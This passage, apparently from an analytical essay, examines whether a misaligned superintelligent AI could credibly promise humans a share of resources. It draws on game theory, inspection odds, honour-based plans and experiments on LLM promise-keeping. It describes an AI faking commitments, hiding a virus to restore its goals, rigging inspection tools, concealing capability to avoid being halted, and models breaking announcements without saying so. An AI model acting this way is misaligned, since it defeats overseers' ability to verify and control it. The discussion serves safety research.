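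Now suppose one owner submits a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If the other owner submits the same program, both earn 2. If one owner switches to a program that cheats, the code no longer matches, so the other program cheats too and the owner who switched earns only 1. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner gains by switching. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that others had already described the matching program before him.

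This program is fragile, because two versions that differ by a single space will cheat each other. Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible one, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no program can cheat FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Suppose a system of proof can show that *if* a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

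1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each of them, so both would then cooperate.
3. The system can therefore show that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" does have a proof.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

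Step 4 relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* has a proof, then both cooperate." Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both *S* and "*S* has a proof", and together these prove that both cooperate. By step 3, both then cooperate. This reasoning proves that if *S* has a proof, both cooperate, which is *S* itself. So *S* has a proof, and it follows that both cooperate.

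Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to FairBots that stop searching at a fixed proof length. Two of these FairBots cheat each other if the limit is too small and cooperate if it is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists how large the limit must be as an open problem.

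The theory supports the idea that an AI's promise can affect what it does later, even without a court or a second meeting. But it assumes that each side has full visibility into the other's true operating procedures, as described in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), and that each side's choice depends on what it finds there.

That second assumption fails once humans have dismantled their laboratories, because they have then cooperated for good, whatever the AI does. FairBot would still cooperate with such a partner, but Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and designed another program, PrudentBot, to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only with partners that would both cooperate with it and cheat a program that always cheats. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but cheats anyone who cooperates unconditionally. An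 AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would keep a deal while humans could still refuse it, but cheat them once they had given everything up. The theory helps only if the AI restricts its later behaviour while humans can still say no.

### Seeing only part of the code

Humans would see much less of an AI than FairBot sees of its partner. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes games in which each program receives only partial information. If a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the advantage of open code disappears. In any stable outcome, that player does whatever suits it best given the other's move. For an AI facing humans without leverage, that would mean breaking the deal.

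Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removed. They also varied how confident a program had to be that its partner was suitable before it cooperated. When programs had to be 80% confident, every stable outcome at 47% transparency was mutual cheating. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be 50% confident, cooperation needed only 14% transparency, or 7% when the information came from similarities in the code. When they had to be certain, it needed full transparency.

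This suggests that humans could make a deal with an AI without understanding everything about it. The percentages don't apply to AIs, though, because each program knew its partner was one of eight. An inspector has no such list for an AI, and an AI that has hidden its intentions may look the same as an honest one in everything the inspector can see.

### Language models that submit programs

Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict behaviour from code. They showed the models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with random characters,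 it was still right 84% of the time. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Next, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play against each other. After every ten-round game, each copy could study its opponent's last program and write a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive copies often wrote code designed to mislead its reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

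The longer-run results depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's, the plain score-maximisers drove out both. As the games went on, the copies also relied less on reading their opponent's code and more on its past behaviour. That habit would be dangerous for humans if their AI had behaved well only because they still had leverage over it.

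In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with short documents in plain language, partly because trying to prove how an arbitrary hostile program will behave is hopeless. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

In Glass's game, one player decides whether to split 60 units equally or take them all, and the other has no say. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Nine strategies played in every combination and in both roles. The winner, which split the units only with strategies that would split with it, scored 59.1. The strategy that always took everything came last, with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

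The game resembles a coexistence deal because the weaker player can't resist. But each player plays both roles. When other strategies were in charge, only the one that always shared gave anything to the strategy that always took. In Glass's scoring, a player earns 4.11 by taking and 3.43 by sharing. A player that was always in charge would therefore do best by taking every time, as an AI with no equal could.

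In all these experiments, the strategy shown is also guaranteed to be the one used. An AI could put a short, readable program in charge of delivering the human share, and humans might be able to check every line, but nothing in the program would stop the AI from replacing it later.

### The used-car problem

Even if an AI can bind itself, humans have to tell a binding change from a false one. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to someone buying a used car. Suppose the car is worth $10,000 to you if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the price is $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. The seller's assurances don't help, because dishonest sellers give them too.

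Humans who sign a coexistence deal give up what they could have had by refusing, which was 440 in the earlier example. If the AI has bound itself, they get 550. If it hasn't, they get 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, or 90 in total. If *p* is the probability that the AI has bound itself, the expected value of signing is 550*p* + 90(1 − *p*), which reaches 440 only if *p* is at least about 76%.

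Humans with a worse alternative could accept worse odds. If refusing were worth only 200 to them, a 24% chance would be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* warns against this kind of reasoning, and imagines a laboratory desperate for a deal because a reckless competitor is two months from building its own superintelligence. The laboratory is right to consider its bad alternative, but its desperation can also lower the odds. If the AI can tell that humans will sign no matter what they find, it has no reason to bind itself.

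Passing an inspection raises the odds that a commitment is genuine if genuine commitments pass more often than false ones. The table shows the chance that a commitment that passes is genuine, assuming that genuine commitments pass 90% of the time.

| Chance before inspection | False ones pass 20% of the time | False ones pass 5% | False ones pass 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 25% | 60% | 86% | 97% |
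| 10% | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% |

Suppose signing the deal requires 76% confidence that the AI's commitment is real. A sceptic who starts at 10% would need an excellent inspection to reach that threshold. One who starts at 1% shouldn't sign even if the inspection catches 99% of false commitments.

Inspection also affects whether the AI binds itself or fakes the commitment. In the same example, binding itself is worth 550 to the AI. If it fakes the commitment and humans believe the fake, it gets 50 in the first period and 960 in the second, or 1,010 in total. If humans catch the fake and fight, it gets 440. A selfish AI therefore prefers to bind itself only if humans would catch at least 81% of fakes. If the inspection also wrongly rejects a fifth of genuine commitments, that figure rises to 85%.

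Inspection works only while humans can still refuse the deal. If they discover the fake in the second period, after their leverage has ended, fighting would bring them 40, which the AI was going to give them anyway. The AI gets 960 either way, so even a perfect inspection at that point wouldn't change what the AI does.

Humans must also be willing to turn down an AI that fails the check. If commercial pressure would make them accept it anyway, the risk of being caught won't deter an AI from faking.

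### What inspectors can establish now

Inspectors can't yet check a commitment of this kind. Levine writes that with current training methods, even a system's own engineers often can't understand its thinking, except by reading the text it writes while it reasons. After AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning to find out how they had planned the attack.

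Such transcripts can reveal a plan to break a deal, but not finding one there is weak evidence that no plan exists. Levine adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. And an AI that sincerely intended to keep its word would write the same reasoning whether or not its commitment would survive later changes.

The AI might also set up a hidden way to reverse its commitment. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that really changes its goals but first hides a virus near its code to restore the old ones later. If it also erased its memory of doing this, even questioning it with a perfect lie detector wouldn't expose the virus, because the AI would believe its own answers. The changed AI would want to find the virus too, and might search for it better than humans could.

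Inspectors could try to find the part of a model that holds the commitment, then strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But Levine describes activation steering, the current technique for this, as often brittle and unreliable.

Humans can test an AI's behaviour without looking inside it, but the tests work only if the AI can't tell them from the real thing. Duclaux and colleagues make this point about any program that others judge by its responses to test cases, since it can behave differently in every other case. To test a coexistence deal, humans would have to convince the AI that they had lost their leverage while secretly keeping it.

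The AI could make itself easier to inspect. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that wants others to believe it to rewrite its code so that its goals are easier to read. If it didn't want to expose everything, it could submit its code to a program both sides had agreed on that revealed only its goals. But the AI might rig any tools it supplied, as might an AI that helps to design a dead-man switch.

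Mathematical proof partly answers that objection. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. The researchers didn't have to trust the models, because a separate program checked every step. A misaligned AI could likewise supply a proof about its successor, and humans could check it with software they had written themselves.

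But humans would also have to know they had proved the right thing. Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than its user intended. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unpredictable world and strong enough to guarantee a good outcome. A coexistence deal needs a narrower guarantee, that the AI will keep leaving humans their share, but nobody yet knows how to state even that as a property of a modern AI's code.

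## Check whether the AI would keep its word as a matter of character

Some people keep a promise because they made it, even when the other side can no longer help or hurt them. An AI with this trait could pass the compliance test without any outside penalty, because it would count breaking its word as a loss. Such an AI could still be misaligned. It might want to fill the universe with paperclips, yet refuse to if that meant breaking a promise.

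If the human claim is small and fixed, a mild dislike of breaking promises might be enough for the AI to keep the deal. But that dislike would have to cover promises to humans and last as long as the deal.

### A plan built on honour

Kaarel's forum post *Honorable AI* proposes a plan that depends on this trait. People would first find or make an AI that is about as capable as a human, could quickly become much more capable, and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would then offer to give it access to the real world and stop restricting it. In return, the AI would promise to spend 1,000 years stopping every attempt to build advanced AI, while disturbing human life as little as possible, and then to leave humans half the universe.

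The promise is meant to change what an honourable AI does afterwards. Kaarel expects most honourable AIs wouldn't treat humans nearly as well if they hadn't promised to. Kaarel knows that dishonourable AIs would agree too, so the promise can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

The argument assumes that the AI never lies, and that it can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing and tell whether it has succeeded. If someone asks such an AI whether it will keep the deal, it can say yes only if it means it. So if it prefers the deal to no deal, it makes itself into an agent that will keep the deal, and then says yes.

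Philosophers call a similar problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you arrive. In town, you gain nothing by paying. But if you are someone who wouldn't pay, he leaves you in the desert. Once humans have no leverage left, an AI is like the hitchhiker in town, who gains nothing by keeping his side of the deal.

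Kaarel argues that honour is a more natural trait than human values or obedience. Human values are hugely detailed, and even another planet's version of humanity would build a future without us in it. Kaarel also finds it hard to see why a creature would evolve to accept correction from whoever happened to run its world. Keeping promises is a simpler trait, and many different histories might produce it.

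Keeping one's word in this way may be "more natural" but still rare. Kaarel guesses that at least one in 100 planets with human-level creatures would have creatures as trustworthy as humans, and that at least 100 living people, about one in 100 million, would keep such a promise to aliens. Together, these guesses imply at least one suitable creature in 10 billion. A commenter puts the figure higher, between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million, because many species may have evolved to read each other's minds better than humans can.

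Given Kaarel's figure, the selection would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If an inspection wrongly passed one dishonourable candidate in a million, it would pass about 10,000 of them for every honourable one. Kaarel would read what candidates wrote about cases like the hitchhiker, check their record of keeping promises, and look for private notes in which they decided to be honest. Candidates that knew someone was looking for honest AIs would have a reason to fake this evidence, so Kaarel would ideally discard them. Kaarel thinks making even one honourable AI would be harder than selecting it.

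Kaarel thinks a long ban on advanced AI would be better than this plan, and has no version of the plan that anyone could carry out before somebody else builds a powerful AI. Kaarel also wouldn't currently make the promise if aliens asked for it, for fear of failing to keep it, but might be able to promise not to kill them.

### Where human honour comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that the benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and that genes for keeping promises only when one's reputation is at stake were hard to evolve. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily. People therefore sometimes keep promises that do them no good, and some have even chosen death over dishonour.

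An AI that needs a good reputation could work out when keeping a promise would help it, without disliking dishonesty. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would happen to find the shortcut evolution found in humans, which was to make them dislike dishonesty itself. If developers trained an AI specifically to keep deals, they expect it would end up with an odd variant of honour, much as people love ice cream because of tastes that evolved for other reasons. For example, an AI might satisfy its liking for kept promises by making billions of trivial promises to copies of itself and keeping every one.

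Even human honour has limits that would matter here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that keeping deals with strangers isn't universal across cultures, and that people who rise to power often betray backers they no longer need. The East India Company offered to help the army commander Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal, but soon the company was effectively ruling it instead. They acknowledge that other rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously, so honour varies widely between people.

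Kaarel could answer that a trait can be a historical accident and still occur often enough to select for. The plan's candidates also needn't come from ordinary AI training. Kaarel imagines simulating whole evolving societies, in which creatures have to plan together and so have reason to be honest with each other.

This answer gives little reassurance about the AIs that companies are building. Kaarel expects that an AI would almost certainly not act honourably in this situation if developers raised its abilities through open-ended practice in mathematics, coding and technology, and then trained it on tests of integrity. The two sides therefore largely agree about AIs of that kind, and their disagreement is mostly about AIs that nobody is trying to make.

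Language models don't fit either picture neatly, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including what people write about promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI trained to talk like an honourable person may keep deals, as long as that persona has a lot of control over what the AI does. They expect the persona to lose control once the AI becomes superintelligent.

### Whether a weak AI can promise for a strong one

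Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even a sincere promise from an AI might not bind the smarter AI it becomes. A commenter on *Honorable AI* asks whether otherwise trustworthy adults keep their promises to children. If they do, a large gap in ability needn't cancel an obligation. But the adult is already more capable than the child when making the promise, whereas the AI would make its promise before becoming smarter.

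Another commenter, TsviBT, gives a reason to expect an AI's honour to weaken as it grows. An agent benefits from being honest only with those who can tell whether it is honest, and humans lose that ability as the AI becomes smarter. TsviBT would want to keep promises to other people, mostly out of concern for them, but might break one made to aliens who ate babies.

Kaarel replies that agents want others to offer them deals even when those others can't read their minds, so they need to be able to say that they will be honourable anyway. An agent that lied about this would find it harder to think and plan with its own community, which discusses such policies. TsviBT thinks this works mainly among very similar agents, who might sincerely talk about honour in general without having a settled attitude to creatures unlike themselves.

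Kaarel also separates two ways a smarter AI might become less honourable. It might stop being honest in new dealings with strangers, or it might drop promises it has already made. Only the second would break a coexistence deal, and Kaarel finds it less likely. It might happen as it did with TsviBT, who within the past decade abandoned one major commitment after rethinking what commitments are for, and still believes that was right. An AI would have many more occasions to rethink its commitments if it learned far more than any human.

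Kaarel thinks an AI that improves itself has a much easier task than people who try to create a kind AI from nothing, because it starts with a character it wants to preserve and can test changes on copies of itself. But Kaarel expects that most people, given powerful ways to improve themselves, would fail to preserve their character. They might come to see their friends and family roughly as they once saw ants. Kaarel thinks careful people near the top of the human range could avoid this, at least for a while.

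One way to reduce the danger is to make slow growth part of the promise. Kaarel suggests that the AI could agree not to improve itself much until it had finished its 1,000-year task, which might need little more than a very able human mind running 100 times faster. This clause has an advantage over most others because it applies first to the young AI, whose honour is still intact. But a coexistence deal has no task after which growth becomes safe, so the clause would have to be permanent. The AI might refuse such a deal, because growing slowly forever could mean giving up far more than the human share.

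### People who could have cheated unseen

Economists have tested whether people keep promises when nobody can punish them. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) paired students in a game that each pair played once. Player A could opt out, in which case both got $5. If A opted in, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. A player A who got nothing therefore couldn't tell which option B had chosen.

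In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. A selfish B would cheat whatever the message had promised. But Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises to roll the die led to much more cooperation. Their explanation was guilt. Let *τ* (tau) be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will roll, and let *γ* (gamma) be how sensitive B is to guilt. If B doesn't roll, A gets 10*τ* dollars less than B thinks A expected, and B feels this as a loss of 10*γτ*. B earns $4 more by cheating, so B rolls if

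10*γτ* > 4.

At *γ* = 0.5, B rolls only if *τ* is above 80%. In this theory, a promise works because B knows it raises A's expectations.

The players might have behaved well because the experimenters could see their choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment that used a double-blind procedure to remove this influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

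If an AI keeps its word because it would feel guilty about disappointing people, its honour would protect humans poorly. It would have little reason to keep a promise that everyone expected it to break, and it could weaken its obligation by gradually teaching people to expect less. An AI that disliked breaking promises even when nobody was disappointed wouldn't have this flaw.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) reports an experiment designed to separate the two motives. In each of eight rounds, 192 students met a new partner and exchanged short messages, usually promising to roll. The computer then picked one student from each pair to make nearly the same choice that B had faced, now in euros. It gave half of these deciders a new partner and let them read that partner's earlier conversation. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise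 from someone else expected about as much as those who had received one from the decider.

| | Same partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders who had promised to roll | 73% rolled | 54% | 52% |
| Deciders who hadn't promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

People who had made a promise rolled much more often for the person they had promised than for a new partner. Guilt about disappointing a partner's expectations can't explain this, because those expectations hardly differed between the two cases. Fondness for the person they had chatted with doesn't seem to explain it either, because keeping the same partner made no difference among people who had promised nothing, although this group was small.

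The table also shows that the promise itself changed the behaviour of only about one person in five. More than half of the deciders rolled even for a stranger they owed nothing, and 27% of those who had promised broke their word.

Other experiments suggest that promises can have even less effect. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports a trust game in which people who promised were more trustworthy even if their message never arrived. But when the researchers stopped people from making promises, average cooperation didn't fall. They concluded that cooperative people are more likely to make promises, and that promising doesn't make anyone more cooperative.

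That conclusion would count against Kaarel's plan, which depends on the promise changing what the AI does. Vanberg's result is better evidence on this point, because chance determined which promisers kept their partners. Still, his students were giving up 4 euros for someone much like themselves, while an AI in a coexistence deal would have to give up something every year for another kind of being.

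### Announcements that models didn't make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in one-shot versions of the six games from the repeated-play experiments. Each model read a prompt listing what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its move. As in the repeated games, the model had to maximise its own payout and faced no penalty for breaking an announcement. The tests covered every possible combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

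| Model | Announcements broken | Broken announcements that the model's reasoning never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

The researchers assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same choices. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. The behavior of Vanberg's students is a reason to doubt this, because they treated someone else's promise almost as if it didn't exist. But the repeated games give the argument some support, since models in them often broke announcements they had written themselves.

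Some of the assigned announcements were also ones that no sensible player would make. In the Public Goods game, a player can contribute from zero to five tokens and always earns most by contributing none. GPT-5 broke about 83% of its announcements there. A player that always contributed nothing would break the same share, because five of the six possible announcements are for more than zero. This suggests that GPT-5 chose its contributions as if there were no announcements.

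Breaking an announcement sometimes helped everyone. In one case, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will catch two and the others four each, so keeping to the announcement would destroy the lake. Catching one fish instead would save the lake and earn the model more. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, compared with 38% when their gain came at the group's expense.

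Another model classified the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In about half, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement but not that the model was breaking it. The prompt called for only brief reasoning, so an omission is weak evidence of what the model considered. But if a model does ignore its promises, inspectors who look for signs of planned deception would find none.

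The experiment gives good reason not to assume that language models keep their word when told to maximise a score. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would keep a promise it had chosen to make, if nobody had told it to pursue only its own gain.

### Promises an AI can't keep, and people who can't cancel them

An honest AI might still promise something it can't do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder the next morning. In the basic setting, the models had no tools and would run again only when the user wrote to them. Four small open models promised a later action, or claimed to have already arranged one, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, and usually explained that it couldn't do what was asked. Tang and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled study of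 scale. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

A young AI's promise about its superintelligent successor could be empty in the same sense if nothing in the AI's design carries the promise forward. When the small models were told about their limits, their failure rate fell to 25%. But nobody can yet tell an AI what it will be like after it has improved itself many times. An honest AI might therefore decline a coexistence deal while a careless or dishonest one accepts it. Kaarel suggests asking only for a promise to try as hard as possible, which an honest AI could make more easily, but it would be harder to tell when the AI had broken such a promise.

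A promise also needs someone who can release the AI from it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant in a team chat has promised a worker, Alice, to do something, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Someone later cancels the request. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or the company's rules, has the right to cancel it.

The smaller of two models from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B, went ahead with the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It acknowledged her message and then lost track of it. The larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, never did this. But when a colleague with no authority told it to drop the promise, it complied in 89% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at remembering what has happened to a promise, but don't learn who may cancel it just by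 being larger.

A written rule about who could cancel a promise helped the stronger models a great deal. Without the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted unauthorized cancellations and dropped its promises without asking in 28% of runs. With the rule, it did so in 1%. The rule helped much less with the small models that lost track of cancellations.

In a coexistence deal, the AI owes its promise to all of humanity, including people not yet born. An AI that kept its word scrupulously might still accept a release from one government, or from a few officials it had persuaded. The deal should state who can release the AI and how, and perhaps forbid any release from the basic human claim. As in the games, however, the researchers wrote the promise for the model. The study shows whether models follow the rules of promising in an office, where they gain nothing by breaking them.

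### Evidence that the trait would last

A convincing test would follow the same AI from a promise through a large gain in ability. Researchers could have half the copies of a model promise, in their own words, to give a weaker party a share of their future earnings, while the other half discussed the idea without promising anything. They would then train both groups until they were far more capable, without rewarding either for paying. Finally, they would show each copy a record of what it had said and let it choose whether to pay or keep the money, in a situation where it had good reason to believe nobody would find out.

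If 90% of the copies that promised to pay did so, and 50% of the copies that made no promise also paid, the promise would have raised the payment rate by 40 percentage points. Researchers could repeat the test with larger gains in ability and see whether that difference shrank. Even 300 independent trials without a breach would show only that the breach rate was probably below 1%, and only for gains of the size tested.

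None of the present studies comes close to testing whether an AI would keep its word as a matter of character. Shi and colleagues tested single moves. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, rather than following one model that remembered its promises as it became more capable. Tang and colleagues tested whether a promise could be kept when the model made it, not whether the model later kept it. In all three studies, people could still retrain or switch off the models, so good behaviour wouldn't have shown what the models would do without that threat.

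A commenter on *Honorable AI* suggests a way to learn more without waiting for a model to grow. Researchers could test many traits besides honour, checking whether a model that shows a trait in ordinary situations, and says it would show it in strange ones, actually does. They could run thousands of copies with no memory of earlier trials, which is impossible with people. If a model's statements about itself were reliable across many traits, they would be better evidence of whether it would keep its promises. But a capable model may still recognise the strange situations as staged.

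Researchers cannot safely test the most important gain in ability, the one that takes the AI beyond human control, so they would have to extrapolate from smaller gains. If models broke more promises after each smaller gain, humans would have a strong reason to refuse a deal that relied on character. A rate that stayed low would be only a weak reason to accept, because a dishonest AI that expected to be tested would also keep its promises until the tests stopped.

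## Choose a combination and put it in place in time

While humans still have leverage, they can refuse to let the AI develop further. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. In the first, humans and the AI share resources on terms that reflect the humans' leverage at the time. Humans can then either halt the AI's development and keep those terms, or let it continue and bargain again once the AI is more capable, needs them less and can hurt them more.

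Humans are better off halting if the second bargain would leave them worse off than the first, but halting can waste a great deal. In Mohseni's worked example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods, and resources become about three times as productive when humans use them. Suppose the AI's degree of care is 0.8. The first bargain gives humans all the resources. By the second period, they would need only 30% to be equally well off, so a binding promise of 35% would leave both sides better off than halting. But humans halt because they can foresee that if the AI no longer needed them and had overwhelming bargaining power, it would leave them only about 1.4%.

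Mohseni repeated the calculation for many combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI didn't care about humans, humans halted at a loss to both sides in 65% of the combinations. That share rose to 86% when the AI's level of care was 0.8, because a better first bargain gives humans more to lose, and it fell to zero only when the level was above about 0.995. These percentages depend on the example's settings.

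If the AI could bind itself in the first period to a share in the second, humans would never halt when both sides could do better. But the parties also have to bargain over the commitment device, and when they install it matters as much as how it is designed. A perfect device negotiated in the second period might guarantee humans their 1.4%. A first-period device with only a 50% chance of holding the AI to 35% would give them more on average, even if they got nothing when it failed.

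### Setting the date

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a similar problem for the United States and China. Each side would control 10,000 units of resources if it dominated the other, and 1 unit if it lost. Forethought assumes each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The table applies the same numbers to an AI that is cautious in this way and to one that wants as many resources as possible on average.

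| AI's chance of winning everything | Smallest share a cautious AI accepts | Smallest share the other AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |

Humans could get an even split from the cautious AI until its chance of winning passed about 92%. With the other AI, every delay that improves its chances reduces what humans can get.

The drawback of acting early is that the enforcement mechanisms would be largely untested. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI could bind itself not to trample weaker ones, and finds that the more speculative methods depend on unsolved technical problems, such as getting AI systems to follow written principles reliably. Research on these problems would have to start well before the negotiations.

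A short first deal would let both sides revisit the terms once they know more. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But Forethought points out that a stronger party gets better terms at renegotiation, and that both sides may race for position as the expiry date approaches. A short deal with an AI would be safer if the AI's growth stopped automatically when the deal lapsed.

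Humans also shouldn't wait until tests show that the AI has become dangerous. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weak. Suppose continuing is worth 100 units to the AI and evaluators catch concealment 60% of the time. The AI then hides its ability if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 40 units. An AI that cares about humans has the same incentive, so concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to let apparently weak ones continue. Humans could avoid the problem by setting a fixed date for putting the safeguards in place, or by limiting how much of the AI's labour, chips and power could come from sources they don't control.

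*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if progress is fast, AI could go very quickly from being so well controlled that humans don't need a deal to being too powerful to want one. Goldstein suggests capping AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. Either would give negotiators more time, though he notes that any compromise allowing some self-improvement also allows some shift in power.

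### What the AI can deliver first

Humans need less enforcement if the AI hands over most of what it promised while they can still stop it. In the running example, the AI owes 1 unit a year, a stream worth 100 units to it today, and would lose 5 units a year if punished. The deal holds if the chance of punishment is at least 20%. If the AI instead hands over 60 units at the start and owes only 0.4 units a year afterwards, a chance of 8% is enough.

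But it can't deliver every part of a coexistence deal in advance.

| Part of the deal | Can the AI deliver it early? | Can the AI undo it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing security holes and hidden copies of itself | Yes, but it may keep some back | It can create new ones |
| Medicines, crop varieties and engineering designs | Yes | Only by stopping people from using them |
| Homes, power stations and food stores | Yes | Yes, by seizing them |
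| Closing some of its own factories | Yes | Yes, by rebuilding them |
| A share of its future output | No | It can refuse to pay |
| Leaving humans alone forever | No | It can stop at any time |

Knowledge is the best thing to ask for, because the AI gains little by taking it back. Humans would still have to check it. The *Taxonomy* expects evidence of misalignment to be easy to verify, but says some safety research might take years to judge. It rates a promise not to take over as less valuable than either the evidence or the research, because humans can't verify the promise when it's made. The AI could give up some of its means of taking over, for instance by pointing out code it had sabotaged, but humans might not know what other means it had kept.

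When humans pay an AI for early performance, a fixed payment for full disclosure would be safer than a bounty for each item disclosed. Transformer warns that a bounty for each confession could teach an AI to scheme and keep the evidence so it can confess later. A bounty for each security hole would likewise give it a reason to make more holes.

The *Taxonomy* suggests asking a misaligned AI for a month of honest work, then using that work to train a replacement that humans have more reason to trust. The AI would want more in return for this work because it would know it was making itself obsolete. The plan also depends on humans being able to recognise honest work.

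A young AI can't deliver everything it promises up front, because it doesn't have most of it yet. In the example based on Fearon's argument, even if humans received everything available in the first period, they would still be 300 units short of what they could expect from fighting. And medicines delivered in the first year wouldn't protect people if the AI later decided to take the land they live on.

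Humans should therefore keep their ability to build a rival until the AI has delivered everything it can. After that, the AI's main remaining promise is to leave humans alone, and the other mechanisms have to enforce it.

### Whether weak mechanisms add up

*Agenda* expresses hope that several imperfect mechanisms might together make a deal workable. If three mechanisms each have a 60% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. But if the AI outthinks the people who designed them, it may defeat all three at once.

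In every row of the next table, each mechanism still has a 60% chance of failing. The rows differ in how much of that risk comes from a single cause that defeats all the mechanisms.

| Chance of a cause that defeats every mechanism | Chance that all three fail | Chance that all ten fail, if humans have ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |

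If the shared risk is 40%, adding seven more mechanisms lowers the chance of total failure by only about two percentage points. Halving the shared risk lowers it by twelve, even with just three mechanisms.

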